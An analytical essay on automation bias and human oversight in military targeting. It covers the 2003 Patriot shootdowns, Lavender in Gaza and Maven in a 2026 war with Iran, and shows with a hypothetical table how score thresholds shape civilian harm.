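On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. Patriot's software classifies an object partly by its flight path and partly by whether it answers a coded radio challenge. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. As the aircraft descended towards its base, its path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

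Those criteria were very broad. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about other aircraft in the area. American investigators found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the missing radio reply, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

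The British board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. A display that gave the reasons for the label, such as the missing reply, might have persuaded them to wait, but they would have had to read and consider it within the same minute.

After this incident, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the 1970s, describes how radar interference produced a false missile track and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The officer did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires unless somebody stops it. The interceptor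 found no missile, but its seeker locked on to the F/A-18.

US Central Command instead concluded that the battery had mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile, according to a 2004 news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. In both accounts, the operators acted on a wrong classification. In Hawley's account, a safeguard meant to give people more control also failed, because the officer using it misunderstood what the software would do next.

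### What the crews did not know

Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The crews' training did not include this information, so crews had little chance of matching their trust to the system's reliability.

Patriot's overall record would also have been a poor guide. American units fired at 11 objects during the invasion, and nine of them (82%) were enemy ballistic missiles. But the only one identified as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it illustrates why a crew needs to know how reliable a system is for the type of target on the screen.

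Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the same period. If each flight counts as one opportunity for a mistake, Patriot units shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 opportunities. Even so, two of their 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The rifle aid's "unknown" signal had the same weakness on a patrol that met mostly friendly soldiers.

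The Board recommended more operator control. The Air Force had already withdrawn Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence, and the units fired no more missiles during the invasion. The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the software's classifications, but by 2017 it had not made the training much longer. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

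The Patriot and Vincennes cases are only partly opposites. The Patriot crews relied too much on a wrong classification, as their training encouraged them to do. The Vincennes crew overlooked correct data, but it also believed a misleading instrument. Both the Tornado and Vincennes shootdowns began with a missing or misread identification signal, and the crews had little time to discover the mistake.

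Similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 after identifying it as a Houthi cruise missile, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes.

### Thresholds set by someone else

An operator can also misjudge a system by not knowing its settings. Dorton and Harper, in *Trustable AI*, describe an incident on an American aircraft carrier during training off Virginia. The software was set to be cautious, so it labelled each unidentified object as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out rather than the most likely one. A junior operator who did not know about this setting reported a threat that could not possibly have been there.

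The same question arises with Lavender, which Israel has used to suggest suspected combatants in Gaza as targets. Press reports in April 2024 described very brief human checks. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, refers to more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign and to reports that many operators approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could approve 37,000 targets in about 206 hours.

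Kahn and colleagues think that account is probably wrong. Citing later reporting from 2024, they write that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The experiment in *Black Box Warfare* found algorithm aversion among Israeli personnel, but this does not prove the account wrong, because people may check advice more carefully in a study than in a war.

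Both accounts could be partly true. If commanders had already decided how much confidence was enough, operators would have had little left to decide, so short checks would not be surprising.

Much depends on the score threshold for targeting. In a hypothetical case, an AI system gives each person a calibrated score for the chance of being a combatant, and everyone who scores above the threshold goes on a target list.

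| Minimum score | People listed | Combatants | Civilians listed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 1,000 | 950 | 50 (5%) |
| **80%** | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 (10%) |
| **70%** | 4,000 | 3,300 | 700 (18%) |
| **60%** | 8,000 | 5,900 | 2,100 (26%) |

Lowering the minimum score from 90% to 70%, without changing the software or its scores, makes the list four times as long and puts 14 times as many civilians on it.

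Choosing a minimum also means deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. If the aim is to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the best minimum is:

minimum score = cost of striking a civilian / (cost of striking a civilian + cost of sparing a combatant)

A minimum confidence score of 90% is right if striking a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a combatant, and 60% is right only if it is one and a half times as bad. A commander who sets the minimum has therefore made a policy decision about how much worse one error is than the other, whether or not anyone has discussed it. This comparison leaves out bystanders, whom a strike can kill even when the target is correctly identified.

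The operator then has little chance to calibrate their trust. If the screen shows only the names on the list, a person who scored 61% looks the same as one who scored 99%. If it also shows the scores, the operator can see that the first case is doubtful, but the rules already treat 61% as enough. The operator could still catch a mistake by finding other evidence, but that would usually take much longer than 20 seconds. In this arrangement, the commander needs calibrated scores most, because the commander has to know how many mistakes each minimum score will cause.

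The Swedish breast screening trial also used thresholds set in advance, but a radiologist still read every scan.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision and other AI to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using it before 2026 performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

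The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes averaged more than one target every 90 seconds, but many people worked at once, so this rate does not measure the time spent on each decision. Former officials said that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

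The Pentagon does not appear to have published an error rate for Maven's recommendations in the war, or said whether users see a confidence score. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early uses of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that Project Maven, the programme behind the system, had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The monitoring group Airwars published the investigation as *Maven's dawn*. Civilian deaths rose, but this does not prove that AI caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

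The best-known error of the Iran war happened on its first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike that killed 123 children at an Iranian school (Erfan, 2026). The Pentagon had not released the review by late October, so the AI's part in the strike remains unresolved. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. If so, it is still unclear what that person saw and had time to check.

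A confidence score might not have prevented the mistake. Software can correctly identify what an old image shows, and justifiably give a high score, even though the building's use has since changed. The user needed to know whether the image was still accurate, which the score would not measure. The date of the image would have been a more useful warning. Knowing that a map was out of date did not help the participants in Bryant and Smith's experiment, but an analyst choosing a fixed target can ask for a newer image.

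### Military rules on human judgement and automation bias

The main American rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires in its 2023 version that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive applies to weapons, so it does not clearly cover software such as Maven that recommends targets to people.

Air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but Patriot's history gives some reason to doubt how much such a requirement achieves. Hawley says nobody has clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

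Two international texts quoted by Kahn and colleagues mention automation bias in military systems. The first is the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and cannot do and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The second is a provisional text from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, which calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The EU's AI Act also mentions automation bias, but it excludes military uses.

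The UN wording is broader, since its measures could include better displays or more time as well as training. Whether training helps depends on what it teaches. The West Point experiment could not show that lessons about AI made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained and had been taught to trust the system.

Neither provision covers the choice of threshold. Suppose a commander accepts a minimum score of 60%, and an operator checks each name carefully and approves those that meet it. The operator shows no automation bias, but in the invented example about a quarter of the people on the list would be civilians.
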